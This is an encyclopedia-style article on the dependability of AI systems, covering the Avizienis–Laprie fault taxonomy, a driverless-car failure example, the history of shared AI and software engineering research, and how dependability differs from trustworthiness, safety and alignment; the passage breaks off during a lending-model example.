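# Dependability of AI systems as a joint subject of AI and software engineering research

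## What dependability means in computing

Dependability is a system's ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. Engineers use the word to cover several older concerns, such as how often a system fails, how quickly it recovers and whether anyone gets hurt. The service may be anything a user relies on, such as connecting a telephone call, braking a car or reading a medical scan.

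The definition goes back to Jean-Claude Laprie, a computer scientist at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse. In 1980 the IEEE Computer Society and the International Federation for Information Processing formed a joint committee to settle the terminology of fault-tolerant computing. In his own list of milestones, Laprie dates his first synthesis to 1985 and a book in five languages to 1992. The version now in general use comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avizienis, Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr, which sorts the subject into attributes, threats and means. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) still takes its basic distinctions from this scheme.

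The lecture slides *Dependability foundations* give a common variant of the definition, in which "reliance can justifiably be placed on the service". "Justifiably" is the important word, because people often trust systems that have merely been lucky so far. A system is dependable if someone can give grounds for trusting it, such as an analysis of its design or a long record of operation.

Avizienis and colleagues add a second definition because every real system fails sometimes, and the first does not specify how much failure is too much. By the second definition, a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Someone therefore has to decide what is acceptable, for which classes of fault and under what operating conditions. In driving, these conditions are called the operational design domain, which might be dry motorways in daylight.

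### The attributes

The 2004 taxonomy divides dependability into five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications. Security combines availability and integrity with a further attribute, confidentiality.

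Engineers usually express reliability as the probability of correct service over a stated period or number of uses, under stated operating conditions. Reliability is easy to confuse with availability. A telephone exchange that drops every call once an hour and recovers within a second is available almost all the time, but it cannot reliably carry a long call.

Attributes can also conflict. A driverless car that never leaves the garage is very safe but useless, so designers trade one attribute against another. They can also set requirements that are too strict, and Avizienis and colleagues count an unjustifiably strict requirement as a fault. Their example is the Advanced Automation System, meant to replace the ageing air traffic control computers of the United States. Its original requirements allowed 3 seconds of complete outage a year, an availability of about 99.99999%. A new contract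 in 1994 allowed 5 minutes, or about 99.999%. The project still failed, at a cost of $1.5 billion.

### Faults, errors and failures

In the study of dependability, "failure", "error" and "fault" have separate meanings, though everyday speech mixes them up. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and a programming bug is one of many kinds of fault.

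A fault can sit in a system for years without effect. Avizienis and colleagues call it dormant until some input or condition activates it and it produces an error. The error may then spread to other parts of the computation, or it may disappear, for instance because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it. A failure occurs only when an error reaches the interface between the system and its user.

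On this account, correct service means doing what the system is intended to do, which may differ from what its written specification requires. A program can meet its specification and still fail if the specification described the job badly. Avizienis and colleagues accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". This problem is worse when no complete specification exists.

The scheme applies at every scale, because a component is itself a system with its own service and its own users. Suppose that an error inside a component reaches the component's output. The component has now failed. For the larger system that contains it, however, nothing has yet gone wrong at the outer boundary. The component's failure is a fault within that larger system, and this fault may cause an error there, which may cause a failure there, and so on outwards:

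fault → error → failure → fault → error → failure → …

In the slides *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell call the step from fault to error "activation", the step from error to failure "propagation", and the step from one system's failure to a fault in the next "causation".

The 2004 taxonomy classifies faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault arises in development or in operation, in hardware or in software, by malice or by accident. Two options for each would give 256 combinations, of which Avizienis and colleagues find 31 likely. They sort these into three overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults such as a bit flipped by radiation, and interaction faults such as an operator's wrong setting. Which group matters most depends on the system. Excluding malicious faults, the slides attribute about 60% of failures in computer systems such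 as back-end servers to development faults, but only 15–20% in larger, controlled systems such as commercial aircraft. Human interaction accounts for 40–50% of failures in the larger systems, though on closer examination these can often be traced back to development as well.

A service can fail in its content or in its timing, as when brakes act a second late. Only some failures trigger a warning, and the warning mechanism can itself fail by missing a failure or raising a false alarm. Failures range in severity from minor, where the harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where the harm is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit.

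### Trained models and the systems around them

In conventional software, a programmer writes the steps that turn an input into an output. A trained model is instead a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. To train an image classifier, developers collect pictures and label each with the right answer. A training program runs a picture through the function, compares the output with the label and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the output closer to the label. It goes through the whole collection this way, usually many times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the right answer is the next word or piece of a word. Further training then adjusts the model towards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dependable AI* explains that such a component's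 function comes from applying algorithms to data, and that the software in operation only executes the resulting model.

Training fits a model's parameters to the examples, so good results on new inputs depend on how closely those inputs resemble the examples. A classifier trained on pictures of streets in summer may do worse on pictures of streets in snow. It still produces an output for every picture, but its outputs for snowy streets were never corrected during training. Researchers call such a difference between training data and later inputs distribution shift. It may arise because the world changes or because the owner uses the model for something new. Fraunhofer IESE lists unfamiliar input data and use outside the intended context among the sources of uncertainty that developers need to quantify.

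The classifier is an AI component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained model. The AI system is the whole that people put to use. In a driverless car, it includes the cameras, the brakes, conventional software, the data and the people who operate the vehicle. Either the component or the system can be more dependable than the other. A car with a mediocre classifier may be safe if other parts catch its mistakes, and a car may be dangerous even though every part works as its designers intended. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the second case a system failure, as opposed to a component failure, and its examples include Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Such failures often come from defining the system too narrowly, as the machine without the organisation around it.

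Bloomfield and Rushby still concentrate on component failures, because they think current AI components are unreliable enough to cause a significant number of them. But they want the whole system to remain the object of concern. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that attention is moving in the wrong direction, from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

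### From a wrong label to a car that does not brake

Suppose an annotator labeling street photographs marks a pedestrian carrying a large board as a road sign. In the taxonomy, this is a non-malicious, human-made development fault. Suppose too that the dataset contains so few pictures of this kind that the one wrong label changes how the model handles them. (Among thousands of correct examples, it would probably make no difference.) Training carries the mistake into the model's parameters, and the finished classifier contains a dormant fault.

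The fault may stay dormant for months of driving, until a person with a board steps off the kerb and the camera image activates it. The classifier's intermediate values are then wrong, which is an error inside the component. When the classifier outputs "road sign", the AI component has failed, probably without any warning signal.

The car has not failed yet, but the wrong classification is a fault for the car. It causes an error in the software's representation of the road, which now contains a fixed object where a person is walking. The planning software may be free of bugs, but it computes a path from this representation, in which nothing requires the car to slow down, so it sends no command to the brakes. When the car continues at full speed, the car as a whole has failed, and its failure is a fault in the traffic around it.

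This outcome was not certain. According to Avizienis and colleagues, whether an error leads to a failure depends partly on the system's structure, above all its redundancy. For example, a radar might detect an obstacle whatever its class. Redundancy can also be accidental. The planning software might slow down for any object in the lane, including road signs, for reasons unrelated to pedestrians. The other factor is whether the system ever uses the wrong part of its state. The next image might produce the right class before the planner uses the wrong one, or the pedestrian might step back.

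It is less clear where to place the blame. An investigator could stop at the label, or go back to the vague instructions given to the annotator, or to a manager who saw no need for a second check. Someone else might point to the missing radar. Avizienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which reflects the judgement involved in naming one. Their slides include the note "facility for stopping recursion" beside the chain. The search for causes has to stop somewhere, and where it stops will largely determine what gets repaired.

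One system depends on another to the extent that the other's failures would affect it, and Avizienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. If the car brakes for pedestrians only when the classifier's output is correct, its designers have trusted the classifier completely, whether or not they thought about it.

### The means, and a model with four states

Engineers have four means of attaining dependability, and each applies to the example. Giving annotators clearer instructions is fault prevention. Having a second annotator find and correct the wrong label is fault removal. Checking a random sample of labels to estimate how many of the rest are wrong is fault forecasting. The radar provides fault tolerance, which means detecting and correcting errors during operation before they become failures. Prevention and removal together make up fault avoidance, the attempt to build a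 system with few or no faults.

None of the four is complete, so Avizienis and colleagues recommend combining them. De Florio (2016), in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*, points out that a fault-tolerant program can at best handle the faults its designers assumed. Against any other fault, it is as defenceless as a program with no fault tolerance.

Bloomfield and Rushby place these strategies on a diagram with four system states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. Each strategy acts on a particular transition between states. They trace the diagram to a 1998 safety manual from the London firm Adelard and to an earlier paper of their own.

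| Transition | Strategy | In the driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| OK to error | Fault avoidance tries to eliminate this transition | A second annotator corrects the label before training |
| Error to OK | Fault tolerance | The radar detects an obstacle and the car brakes in spite of the wrong class |
| Error to safe failure | Failure management steers failures this way | The car detects a conflict between its sensors and pulls over |
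| Safe failure to OK | Recovery, as part of failure management | A technician finds the cause and returns the car to service |
| Error to unsafe failure | The transition that the strategies above aim to prevent | The car hits the pedestrian |
| Unsafe failure to OK | Resilience | The operator withdraws the fleet, and engineers correct the data and retrain the model |

They illustrate this with a railway. A train that fails and stops is in a state of safe failure, and the operator recovers by taking it out of service. A crash is an unsafe failure, and resilience may then mean revising the whole signalling system. Both responses return the system to the OK state at some cost, which is often large in the second case.

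Which states are safe depends on the system. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) defines a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A halted train will often meet that definition, but a car halted in the fast lane of a motorway may not, and an aircraft cannot halt in the air.

"Resilience" has the least settled meaning of these terms. Avizienis and colleagues list it as a synonym of fault tolerance, while the 2026 paper on edge computing describes it as resistance to a disturbance followed by recovery. Bloomfield and Rushby use it only for what happens after a failure. Their usage is the most helpful because it separates preventing a failure from coping with one.

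The diagram also simplifies how systems fail. Shaw (2024), in *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design*, objects that state-transition models of failure are too crude, because degraded service in real systems is a continuum that depends on the application. For example, a car that drives more slowly in rain because its cameras see less is neither quite OK nor in failure. The 2004 taxonomy partly accounts for this with degraded modes, in which a system still offers some of its service, but these modes are also discrete. Shaw also counts insurance among the remedies, although it compensates the people who bear the loss rather than repairing the machine.

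Parts of this scheme are hard to apply to learned behaviour. Recognising a failure requires knowing what correct service would have been, but Fraunhofer IESE observes that developers often cannot completely describe the requirements on an AI system. Errors are hard to recognise inside a model because engineers cannot interpret its millions of parameters. Faults are hard to locate because, as *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes, wrong behaviour can emerge from a learning algorithm that contains no programming mistake. Faults that arise in learned systems also need their own classification. Classical fault avoidance requires a thorough understanding of how a component works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for AI at present, so they rely mainly on fault tolerance, with guards that check the AI component while it runs.

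## How AI researchers and software engineers came to share the subject

Software engineers began to study the quality of AI software in the 1980s, when much of it consisted of expert systems. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection". A separate program, called an inference engine, combines the rules to reach a conclusion. Developers obtained the rules by interviewing specialists, tried them on examples and added another rule whenever the system could not handle a case, but this procedure included no criterion for deciding when the system was finished.

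### Expert systems and a report for NASA

By the late 1980s, NASA's Langley Research Center had a prototype expert system for monitoring faults in aircraft, and similar programs were candidates for the cockpits of airliners. Under a contract with Langley, Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, asked which established methods for checking software would also work for AI, and where AI would need methods of its own. (This is the John Rushby who wrote with Bloomfield more than thirty years later.)

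Rushby traced the difficulty to two meanings of "AI", a distinction he took from the software engineer David Parnas. In one sense, AI is the use of computers for problems that previously required human intelligence. Such problems tend to be ill-defined, so nobody can state exactly what the program should do, and users may not notice when it fails. In the other sense, AI is a set of techniques, at that time mainly rules of thumb for searching among possible answers. Programs that used these techniques could produce wildly different outputs from very similar inputs, so passing a set of tests was weak evidence that a program would work on any other case. Trained models use different techniques, but both difficulties apply to them too.

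Few customers asked for anything better. Rushby cites Christopher Green and Marlene Keyes, who in 1987 described a vicious circle in which nobody required verification of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, nobody knew how because nobody had done it, and nobody did it because nobody required it.

His solution was to distinguish inherent differences between AI and other software from differences of habit. Most of the code in an AI system is conventional, including the inference engine. If its developers write no requirements, hold no reviews and release a prototype as a product, the cause is their working culture, and existing methods can correct it. Inherent differences call for new methods, above all methods for examining the knowledge in a system separately from the code that uses it. He also proposed specifying a system's minimum acceptable performance separately from its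 desired performance, so that engineers could at least verify the minimum.

For critical uses, he wanted developers to abandon rule sets that had no causal model to explain why the rules hold. He concluded that the software with the strictest requirements should be the least "AI-like" in its behaviour.

Rushby also doubted that every expert system was worth building. One of his examples was a comparison by Moninger and colleagues of ways to predict the severity of hailstorms from radar images. On 453 test cases, a purpose-built expert system reached a skill score of 0.38, while a simple linear formula fitted to 75 storms of known severity reached 0.36. Rushby thought that such formulas might compete with expert systems on some tasks "at a tiny fraction of the cost". A fitted linear formula is about the simplest trained model, and training on data later replaced hand-written rules in most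 of AI.

Rushby could not estimate how reliable expert systems were in use, because he knew of no systematic failure data for any AI software. He recommended that researchers collect such data.

### Deep learning and the workshop of 2020

The question returned around 2010, when companies began using deep learning, the training of large neural networks, for speech recognition, image recognition and translation. Engineers again had components whose behaviour they could not fully specify. This time they could not read the components' knowledge either, because it was stored in parameters instead of written rules.

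In *Workshop on Dependable AI Systems*, Wolter and Leucker (2020) invited researchers from any branch of AI to discuss dependability, along with researchers from software engineering and formal methods, the field that uses mathematical proof to check programs and designs. They call a system dependable if it meets functional safety requirements and its performance is "intuitive throughout all situations". For example, a dependable household robot will not hurt its owners. If it can shop for tomatoes, it should also recognise a tomato and handle it carefully everywhere else, including in unfamiliar situations.

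The safety requirement is familiar from conventional engineering, but the demand for intuitive performance comes from a worry specific to AI. People who watch a robot choose a ripe tomato will assume that it knows what a tomato is, and they will rely on the robot in the kitchen too. That assumption would be reasonable about another person, but it may be wrong about a trained model, because the kitchen may look nothing like the training data.

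An engineer in the tradition of Avizienis and colleagues would probably handle the risk differently, by stating the robot's operating conditions, such as supermarket shelves, and promising nothing about kitchens. Wolter and Leucker's definition would not count that robot as dependable, even if it never failed in a shop. Taken literally, their definition is too strict to use, since no robot performs well in all situations and the definition allows no acceptable rate of failure. But it does reflect the fact that users form their own expectations of a system and act on them, which a list of operating conditions can miss.

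### Counting the research

By 2020, research in this area was growing quickly. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues, 2021) is a mapping study, a survey that sorts a literature by topic and method. The researchers searched the Scopus database for work published between January 2010 and March 2020 and kept 21 relevant papers from 116 results. Following the references in those papers and the later papers that cited them added 56 more, and a second round added 171, for a total of 248. The researchers stopped there because the field was still growing and their resources were limited, so the true number was probably higher.

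More than two-thirds of the 248 papers had appeared since 2018, and the annual number rose from 4 in 2015 to 102 in 2019. Over a quarter dealt with the automotive industry, mostly because of driverless cars.

Martínez-Fernández and colleagues also recorded which qualities each paper tried to improve. They found 378 mentions of 40 qualities, and 179 of these mentions (47%) fell in a group they named "dependability & safety". That group is broad, including safety (74 mentions), robustness (40), reliability (25) and security (19). Much of the work was therefore about preventing harm in vehicles and similar machines, and rather little was about how often a system fails.

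Testing and software quality received the most attention from researchers, while maintenance received very little. This is a serious gap because trained models may need retraining whenever real-world conditions no longer match their training data. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues also found too little work on explainability, transparency and usability. Of 156 empirical studies, 65% did not discuss any threats to validity, which are reasons their results might be misleading.

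Later counts cover narrower topics. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (2024) identifies 126 studies up to July 2023 on working out and recording what an AI system should do, whereas Martínez-Fernández and colleagues had found 17. Different search rules explain some of the difference, but the subject has clearly grown. Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software*, searched for work published between January 2020 and January 2026. They kept 20 of 3,628 search results and found 13 more studies by following references and citations, for a total of 33. The total is low because they included only software engineering studies of quality, so it is not evidence of a decline. The most common complaint in these studies was that existing models of software quality do not suit AI.

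### Engineering for AI and AI for engineering

All of these counts concern software engineering for AI (SE4AI), the use of software engineering methods to build and check AI systems. AI for software engineering (AI4SE) is the use of AI to build and check software of any kind. Testing a driverless car's image classifier is an example of SE4AI, while training a model to find bugs in payroll software is an example of AI4SE.

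There is far more research on AI for engineering than on engineering for AI. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues cite a review by Wang and colleagues in which only 15 of 906 studies combining machine learning with software engineering were about engineering for AI. Language models have since added to the imbalance. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites a count of studies on language models in software engineering that rose from 7 in 2020 to 273 in 2023. The formal methods researchers whom Wolter and Leucker invited had also long used AI for their own purposes. *Application of AI to formal methods* (2024) covers 457 studies of such use, the earliest from 1972.

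Some software engineers worry about the balance of research at the main conferences. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) classified all 4,790 research papers published at three leading software engineering conferences from 2018 to 2026, except one conference's 2026 papers, which were not yet available. By 2025, AI was central to more than half of the papers. Of the 1,939 AI papers across all years, 95.7% applied AI to an engineering task or evaluated and supported its use, and 4.3% questioned the approach or developed alternatives. These categories do not correspond to the two directions of research, since a paper on testing driverless cars may also count as supporting the use of AI.

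The exact share is uncertain because a language model assigned the categories from titles and abstracts. On a sample of 88 papers, it disagreed with human coders in 14% to 17% of cases, several times the 4.3% share. However, Saghi and colleagues resolved ties in favour of the rare category. They also quote an anonymous researcher who predicts that software engineering research will become "an AI application area" and eventually disappear.

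Tools such as coding assistants involve both directions. A coding assistant is an AI system, so the people who build it need engineering for AI. Its users are using AI for engineering, and if the software they write contains a trained model, they need engineering for AI as well.

A workshop in San Francisco in February 2026 shows how far attention has moved towards such tools. The Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computer scientists set research agendas, held it with the IEEE Computer Society. Mackoul (2026) announced that specialists in AI, software engineering, programming languages, cybersecurity and systems engineering would draw up a research roadmap. The resulting report, *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), presents nine findings and nine recommendations, mostly about AI as a means of producing and running software.

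Burns and colleagues recommend developing new models that generate a program together with a formal proof that it is correct. AI researchers, who know how to train such models, would need to collaborate with formal methods researchers, who know what a valid proof requires. Access may be an obstacle, because companies control the leading models and the computers needed to train them. Burns and colleagues fear that academic researchers will be left to evaluate commercial products after companies have built them.

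### What each side brings and lacks

AI researchers bring learning methods and a common way of measuring progress, the benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, and their use has spread to engineering for AI. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues had to add benchmarks to their standard list of research methods, and 35 of the 156 empirical studies used them.

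An average score leaves out much of what an engineer needs to know. A classifier that scores 99% may fail on every pedestrian carrying a large board. The score does not show how often such pedestrians appear on a particular route, or how serious a mistake would be. Engineers are used to describing performance for a particular kind of use. In Rushby's illustration, a text editor might have a 0.97 probability of running for eight hours without failure when a secretary uses it, but only 0.83 when a hacker does.

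Engineers also have methods for writing requirements, selecting tests and learning from failures, and they have long experience in deciding where a system begins and ends. *What Next?* (2023), a set of slides for the International Federation for Information Processing's Working Group 10.4 on dependable computing, gives an example of an unreliable program for booking hospital beds. The program can be part of a highly reliable booking service because skilled staff work around its failures. Brian Randell, who wrote the slides and worked on the 2004 taxonomy with three others, would also count all the training data as part of the system around an AI program.

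The same group had held a workshop on AI in January 2022. To open it, Pattabiraman, Vieira and Elnozahy (2022), in *IFIP WG 10.4 Workshop Winter'22*, listed what each community could offer the other. Dependability researchers could offer decades of experience with aircraft, medical systems and banking, and in particular knowledge of what works at scale. But they would find AI unfamiliar because it often lacks a clear notion of correctness, its blind spots are hard to discover, and it can be attacked in more ways than conventional software. AI researchers could offer ways to find patterns in failure data and to speed up testing and fault injection, which means deliberately inserting faults to see how a system responds.

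This exchange is somewhat unbalanced, because dependability researchers would help to make AI systems dependable, while AI researchers would mostly supply tools for dependability research. The list omits changes to training that would make models more dependable, although AI researchers are best placed to develop them.

Engineers still lack the failure records that Rushby asked for in 1988. IFIP WG 10.4's *The Past Shapes the Future* (2026) lists the priorities for intelligent vehicles up to 2030 that the working group named at its May 2026 meeting in Lithuania. They include better field data on incidents and on the occasions when a remote operator has to help a vehicle, as well as quantitative criteria for accepting AI systems. The failure records may still be missing partly because failures of AI systems are hard to recognise.

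### The workshops of 2026

Calls for papers give a rough picture of current work. Two are for workshops at DSN, an international conference on dependable systems and networks. *DSML 2026* (2026) announces the ninth workshop in a series on dependable and secure machine learning, and *CRAI 2026* (2026) announces a first workshop on AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. *AID 2026* (2026) invites papers for a workshop at IEEE PRDC, another dependable computing conference, in Hong Kong in December. The AI-SS (2026) workshop took place in April at EDCC, the European Dependable Computing Conference.

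DAIES is part of SafeComp, a conference on computer safety, and covers AI in embedded systems, the small computers inside machines. It issued its *Call for Papers* (2026) in March. *SQA4AI 2026* (2026) is part of SANER, a software engineering conference, and ReSAISE (2026) addresses both AI and software engineering researchers.

| Workshop | Host conference or audience | Kinds of work | Direction |
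|---|---|---|---|
| DSML | DSN (dependable computing) | Distribution shift, hardware faults, attacks on models, failures of generative AI | Engineering for AI |
| CRAI | DSN (dependable computing) | Dividing agent systems into modules with clear interfaces and limits on how far faults can spread | Engineering for AI |
| AID | IEEE PRDC (dependable computing) | Reliability and safety of AI, attacks on models, AI that finds vulnerabilities or generates secure code | Both |
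| AI-SS | EDCC (dependable computing) | Assurance, resistance to attack, formal verification, incident analysis, regulation | Mainly engineering for AI |
| DAIES | SafeComp (safety) | Safe architectures, testing and monitoring for AI on small computers with strict time limits | Engineering for AI |
| SQA4AI | SANER (software engineering) | Code and design quality in systems with AI components | Engineering for AI |
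| ReSAISE | AI and software engineering researchers | Reliability and security of AI tools for programming, testing and repair | Both |

These meetings can be small. AI-SS's *Co Chair TPC Chair Report* (2026) lists 16 submissions and a programme committee of 29 people. Aad van Moorsel gave the AI-SS keynote, "The Uneasy Marriage of AI and Dependability". On the same day in the same city, ACQUIRE (2026) brought AI and software engineering researchers together in a separate workshop on the quality of AI-written code.

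### One community or several

There is some evidence of a single community. The workshops have overlapping topics, and several explicitly aim to bring dependability and AI researchers together. Many participants also share the 2004 taxonomy as a reference, which had 7,472 citations on Google Scholar by June 2023, according to Randell. The working group now regards AI as its central challenge and wants to adapt its established principles, such as redundancy and formal specification.

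There is stronger evidence that the two communities were largely separate. In his 2023 slides, Randell compared the 369 people who attended DSN in 2021 with the 15,530 who attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. The years differ, but ordinary yearly variation would not explain a fortyfold difference. His search for books on Amazon returned 181 results for "computer" and "dependability" together, and more than 50,000 for AI. He proposed that the two communities write a joint "State-of-the-Two-Arts" report and run experiments together on open-source AI systems. But he had to ask whether the group's members had the contacts to organise this, which suggests that the two communities had little to do with each other.

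Six of the seven workshops in the table meet outside AI conferences, five at conferences on dependable or safe computing and one at a software engineering conference. AI researchers who attend these six therefore go to another field's conference. The selection exaggerates the pattern, because AI researchers also hold meetings about robustness and safety under other names.

Researchers do not all use the word "dependability" in the same way. Wolter and Leucker require intuitive performance, whereas Pattabiraman and colleagues tentatively propose six conditions, including fairness and transparency, which the 2004 taxonomy does not list among its attributes. The SQA4AI call is about the quality of systems with AI components but does not use the word. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues found that most papers did not define their terms for the AI systems they studied.

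On this evidence, several communities share some problems, and dependability researchers are making most of the effort to bring them together. Rates of co-authorship and citation between the two sides would be a better test than attendance or book searches. A claim that an AI system is "dependable" may mean that it has a high average score, that it rarely fails under stated conditions, or that it behaves well in situations nobody has tested, and each of these needs different evidence.

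## Dependability compared with trustworthiness, safety and alignment

Researchers in dependable computing and in AI use several of the same words differently. Engineers who follow Avizienis and colleagues treat "trustworthiness" as a synonym for dependability, and regard safety as one part of it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that AI researchers tend to use "safety" for the general property a system should have, and "trustworthiness" for the means of achieving and assuring it. A "safety team" at an AI company may therefore do work that an engineer would call reliability or security.

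### Trustworthiness and trust

In AI policy, trustworthiness is wider than dependability. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines that call an AI system trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists the requirements that the group derived from this definition: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social well-being and accountability. Of these, only technical robustness and safety clearly falls within dependability, although privacy overlaps with confidentiality, which engineers count as part of security.

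Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the EU's AI Act brings trustworthiness closer to engineering by using "correct functioning" as a proxy for it. A system functions correctly in a particular use if it continues to meet a set of explicit requirements. This resembles correct service, except that lawmakers rather than the owner set some of the requirements.

Trust is a person's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of whatever the person trusts. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) takes its main definition of trust from a 1995 paper by Mayer and colleagues. Under that definition, trusting someone means being willing to be vulnerable to their actions because one expects them to do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust depends on how able, benevolent and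 honest the other party seems. They call honesty "integrity", a term Avizienis and colleagues use for the absence of improper alterations.

Philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which matches what a system can actually do, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Dependability requires both. Baltes and colleagues point out that each can occur without the other. For example, someone who has read a convincing but forged test report has justified trust that doesn't match what the system can do, while someone who makes a lucky guess may have well-grounded trust without any evidence.

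Some researchers confuse trust, which is a user's attitude, with trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Baltes and colleagues criticise studies that measure trust in coding assistants by how often developers accept the suggested code. Developers may accept code because they are short of time, and many use assistants whose accuracy they distrust.

Some philosophers doubt that people can trust AI, because a machine without consciousness cannot betray anyone. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Commission's expert group, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and said that companies would use the phrase to look ethical. Dependability avoids this dispute because it requires only reliance, and people can rely on a machine, as they rely on a bridge, without expecting loyalty from it.

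### Safety, security and alignment

For engineers, safety is about how bad the consequences of failure are. A lift that stops between floors every day is unreliable but may be safe. Security overlaps with dependability and is mainly about attackers, who look for a system's weak points, whereas ordinary faults are not deliberate.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals that people intend. In a narrow sense, these are the goals of its developers and users. In a wide sense, they are goals that are good for people in general. Alignment concerns a system's goals, whereas dependability concerns whether people can count on its results. For example, an assistant that tries to do what its user wants but often makes arithmetic mistakes is aligned but not dependable.

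| Term | Meaning | Difference from dependability |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, in dependable computing | The same as dependability | None |
| Trustworthiness, in AI policy | Being lawful, ethical and robust | Includes fairness, transparency and accountability |
| Trust | A person's willingness to rely on something | Belongs to the person and may be misplaced |
| Safety, for engineers | Absence of catastrophic consequences | One of its attributes |
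| Safety, for many AI researchers | The general goal of preventing harm from AI | Includes misuse and misalignment, and may leave out harmless failures |
| Security | Availability, integrity and confidentiality, mainly against attackers | Adds confidentiality and leaves out some attributes, such as maintainability |
| Alignment | Pursuit of intended goals | Does not require competence |

### Trustworthiness in research on AI ethics

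For *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched AIES and FAccT, two AI ethics conferences, for papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness". They found 241 and kept 43 that helped to explain or measure trustworthiness. They sorted the ideas in these papers into seven themes, including transparency, auditing, fairness and people's habit of treating machines as human. Only one theme, justified reliance on a system's reliability and technical robustness, is close to dependability.

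The researchers also checked the papers against the dimensions of trustworthiness in an international standard. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers, and accountability and explainability in 12. Robustness and security each came up in 4, and safety and reliability in only 3.

Mehrotra and colleagues criticize research on trustworthy AI for concentrating on technical attributes such as reliability and robustness and neglecting social ones. Their own counts do not support this criticism about reliability. The counts suggest that ethics researchers care more about whether people can inspect a system than about how often it fails. The choice of papers may partly explain this, since researchers with results on failure rates would probably publish elsewhere or use a different word.

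These papers also offer little evidence. Thirty-four of the 43 did not explicitly verify or validate anything. Five of the other nine relied on surveys, which measure what people think of a system but reveal little about whether it deserves their trust. Mehrotra and colleagues criticise the same confusion that Baltes and colleagues found in software engineering. They add that users cannot expect vendors to correct it, because a company has little reason to advertise that its product is mediocre.

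### What practitioners mean by trustworthy

Software practitioners use "trustworthy" in a sense much closer to dependability. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners, held in March and April 2026, in fields such as telecommunications, defence, car making, banking and government. All were either adopting generative AI to develop software or designing systems that contain it. Three teams, in Sweden, Italy and the United States, shared a loosely structured list of questions and then looked for common themes in the transcripts.

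The practitioners largely agreed that a trustworthy system performs its intended task every time and "does nothing it is not supposed to do". An architect of defence surveillance systems gave communicating with a secret server as an example of unwanted behaviour. Some interviewees added other requirements, such as privacy, legal compliance or a record that auditors can follow, but fairness is not part of the common definition.

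The sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks. The definition is their summary of what 18 people said in different words, and they used language models to help summarise the interviews. Even so, people who build mobile phone networks and people who write insurance software gave similar answers.

Bosch and colleagues see a fundamental tension between this definition and generative AI. A generative model usually chooses its output partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. The defence architect had said that people would stop using a system that behaved like this. When pressed, he accepted that the wording could vary as long as the facts were correct. He also suggested letting agents retry until a result fell within an acceptable margin of error. An architect of driver assistance software was less hopeful. He said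 of the current methods, "We don't have trustworthiness at all". His target is one failure in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ failures per hour).

From such answers, Bosch and colleagues distinguish four ways of establishing trust: measuring results in use, disciplined engineering, accepting a bounded rate of error, and containing the AI within a restrictive architecture. Organisations often combine them. (Whether to put more trust in the model or in the architecture is a dispute of its own.)

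Random variation in an AI system's output is in tension with dependability, but less than it seems, because hardware also fails at random and engineers have long expressed reliability as a probability. Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a program can give the same wrong answer every time. Practitioners lack a known failure rate for a particular use and a way to notice individual failures.

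### A lending model and a chatbot

Suppose a bank's model refuses loans to people from one district more often than to equally creditworthy people elsewhere. It always gives the same answer to the same application, and it has run for years without interruption. Its dependability depends on what the bank intends it to do. If the bank wants to lend to everyone who would repay, each mistaken refusal is a failure and the model is unreliable for that district, but if the bank only wants few defaults, the model may be delivering correct service. Safety in the engineering sense does not determine which view is right, because a refused loan is rarely a catastrophe.

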